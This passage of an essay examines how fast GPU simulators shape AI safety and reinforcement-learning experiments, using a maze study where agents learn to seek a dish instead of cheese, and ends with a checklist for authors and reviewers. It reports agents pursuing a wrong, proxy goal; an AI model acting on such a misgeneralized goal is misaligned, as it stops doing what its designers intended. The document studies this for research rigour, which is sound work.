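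A simplified network shows why this works. Suppose its first layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs. When the cheese is on the dish, the cheese grid and the six dish grids are identical, so training changes all seven sets of weights by the same amount, *u*. When the two objects are apart, the dish produces a signal of 6*u* and the cheese a signal of *u*. Real networks are more complicated, but training may push them towards the dish in a similar way.

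With one dish grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues added more dish grids, domain randomization became much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents, while the adversarial methods performed about as well as before. The adversaries also chose distinguishing levels about equally often regardless of the number of dish grids.

In this task, the benefit of adversarial training depends on the number of dish grids, which the researchers chose. With one grid, there was little failure to prevent. The finding that domain randomization needs 1% distinguishing levels is specific to six grids and should not guide the choice of training data elsewhere.

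The paper's main result is better supported. The other two tasks have no repeated grids, and domain randomization failed more easily there, needing about 10% distinguishing levels. The adversarial methods did better in Cheese in the Corner, and the best of them also did better in Keys and Chests. But neither team varied the share of distinguishing levels in Procgen's own maze, so it is unknown whether the 10% threshold would hold with images, varying sizes and Procgen's walls.

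The team did not have to give up images to use JAX. CRAX, for example, renders camera images on the GPU. Training from images is slower, though, and can give different results. Tomilin and colleagues trained four algorithms from images on their eight easiest tasks. On five tasks, none learned a useful policy. On the other three, every algorithm earned less reward than when it was trained from a list of numbers describing the robot and its surroundings, and the safe algorithms had more trouble staying within the limit.

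### How much the simulators explain

The questions that safety researchers study in grids are older than the fast simulators. *AI Safety Gridworlds* appeared in 2017 and ran on a CPU. Two of the maze tasks are based on ideas posted on the Alignment Forum in 2019. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Evan Hubinger suggested a maze in which an agent might learn a location instead of the intended goal, and Matthew Barnett suggested one in which keys are scarce in training and plentiful later. Researchers chose these small worlds because they are easy to understand and control. Fast simulators made it possible to run the experiments many more times.

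How easily an environment can be differentiated explains even less about why researchers choose it. Gridworlds have no useful derivatives, and the experiments described earlier on wrong goals, social dilemmas and shutdown don't use any. The bias towards smooth physics mostly affects robotics and driving. In the rest of safety research, how easily an environment can be compiled is more likely to have influenced the choice.

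Researchers already relied on few environments before fast ones were common. *JaxMARL* cites a 2022 analysis of 75 recent papers on multi-agent learning, which found that half used a single environment and another 30% used two. The analysis covers only one period, before JaxMARL existed, so it can't show whether the range has narrowed since. Checking that would take the same count for each year, along with the number of papers that used a compiled environment and the number that studied a question no compiled environment could represent.

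Research on safety limits for robots has hardly begun to shift to GPU simulators. Tomilin and colleagues write that the field still relies mostly on CPU simulation. Of the eight safety benchmarks they list, including their own, five run only on CPUs and one runs partly on GPUs. The field's existing results are therefore unlikely to reflect a preference for GPU environments, though that could change if CRAX becomes popular.

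Slow simulators had biases too. The original StarCraft combat tasks have so little randomness that an agent can win many of them by following a fixed list of moves, without looking at the battle. In one task, an agent that acts at random gets about 10 of the 20 available reward points, because most of the reward is for damaging enemies rather than winning. The game engine also doesn't allow teams that mix units from different species. SMAX, the JAX version in *JaxMARL*, allows custom units and gives half of the reward for winning, but it leaves out several features, including three kinds of unit with special abilities and one species' rechargeable shields.

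A fast simulator can help researchers discover when a result is fragile. Rutherford and colleagues test each agent on 10,000 random, solvable levels, then retest it on the ones where it does worst so that bad luck in the first test doesn't exaggerate the problem. Researchers in this field usually test on a few hand-designed levels, which can easily miss an agent's weak points.

Finally, researchers can change their tools. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing software and algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Simulators are easier to change than chips, and coding agents can now translate some environments for a few dollars. This makes it cheaper to work outside the usual set of environments, but translation doesn't make discontinuities differentiable or remove the need for fixed array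 sizes.

This evidence suggests that the choice of simulator has biased the details of experiments more than the choice of questions. Those details include what agents see, how many there can be, how hard the floor is and which algorithm trains them. They deserve checking, because the six dish grids show that a single detail can determine whether a failure appears.

### A check for authors and reviewers

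#### Name what the port dropped or changed

A paper should list the differences between its environment and the one it imitates, and explain how each might affect the main result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do much of this in an appendix. The paper should also list any features the researchers added to make the failure clearer, like the repeated dish, and report results at several strengths of each feature. If the failure disappears at the weakest setting, the paper should report that in the main text.

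#### Repeat the main result somewhere slower or harsher

The repeat can be small if it tests a large effect. In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization failed when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while all the adversarial methods worked. A researcher could train four agents with domain randomization and four with prioritized level replay in Procgen's maze, again with 1% of levels distinguishing. Prioritized level replay needs no maze solver or level editor, so it should be the easiest adversarial method to move to Procgen.

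If the two methods were equally good, the chance that all four agents of one kind would seek the corner and none of the other kind would, or the reverse, is about 3% by Fisher's exact test. A smaller difference would need more runs to confirm. At 30 hours for each ordinary run and 60 for each adversarial run, the eight runs would take 360 GPU-hours. Even if an A100 were no faster than the old V100, they would cost about $490 at the price used earlier, or about 9% of the cost of the whole maze study.

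If the result didn't hold in Procgen, the researcher could use the fast version to help find out why, restoring first the varying size, then the maze algorithm, then the images. Eight maze runs take about eight GPU-hours, so testing the first two features would cost about $22 in total. Delfosse and colleagues' Atari agents took four times as long to train from pixels as from lists of objects, and at that ratio the test with images would cost about $43.

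#### Change the contact and the algorithm

For robots, the researcher should measure the policy's failure rate at two or more levels of contact stiffness, and test the final policy in a separate physics engine with hard contact. If one training method looks safer than another only with soft contact, the paper should not call it safer in general.

Repeating an experiment with a different kind of algorithm is often cheap. Ten runs of SAC on CRAX's arm task would cost about $19, not counting the tuning needed for a fair comparison.

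#### Report what the simulator could not express

Readers can't tell from a finished paper which experiments the researchers gave up on, so researchers should disclose how the simulator limited their work. A sentence or two is usually enough: "We fixed the number of agents at four because a growing population would not fit in memory. Our results may not apply to agents that can copy themselves." They should also name any environment they tried and abandoned because it was too slow.

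Reviewers can ask which environment the authors would have chosen if every environment ran at the same speed. If they would have chosen a different one, that environment is the best place for the small repeat. If even eight runs there would take too much compute, the authors can limit their claim to the kind of environment they tested.
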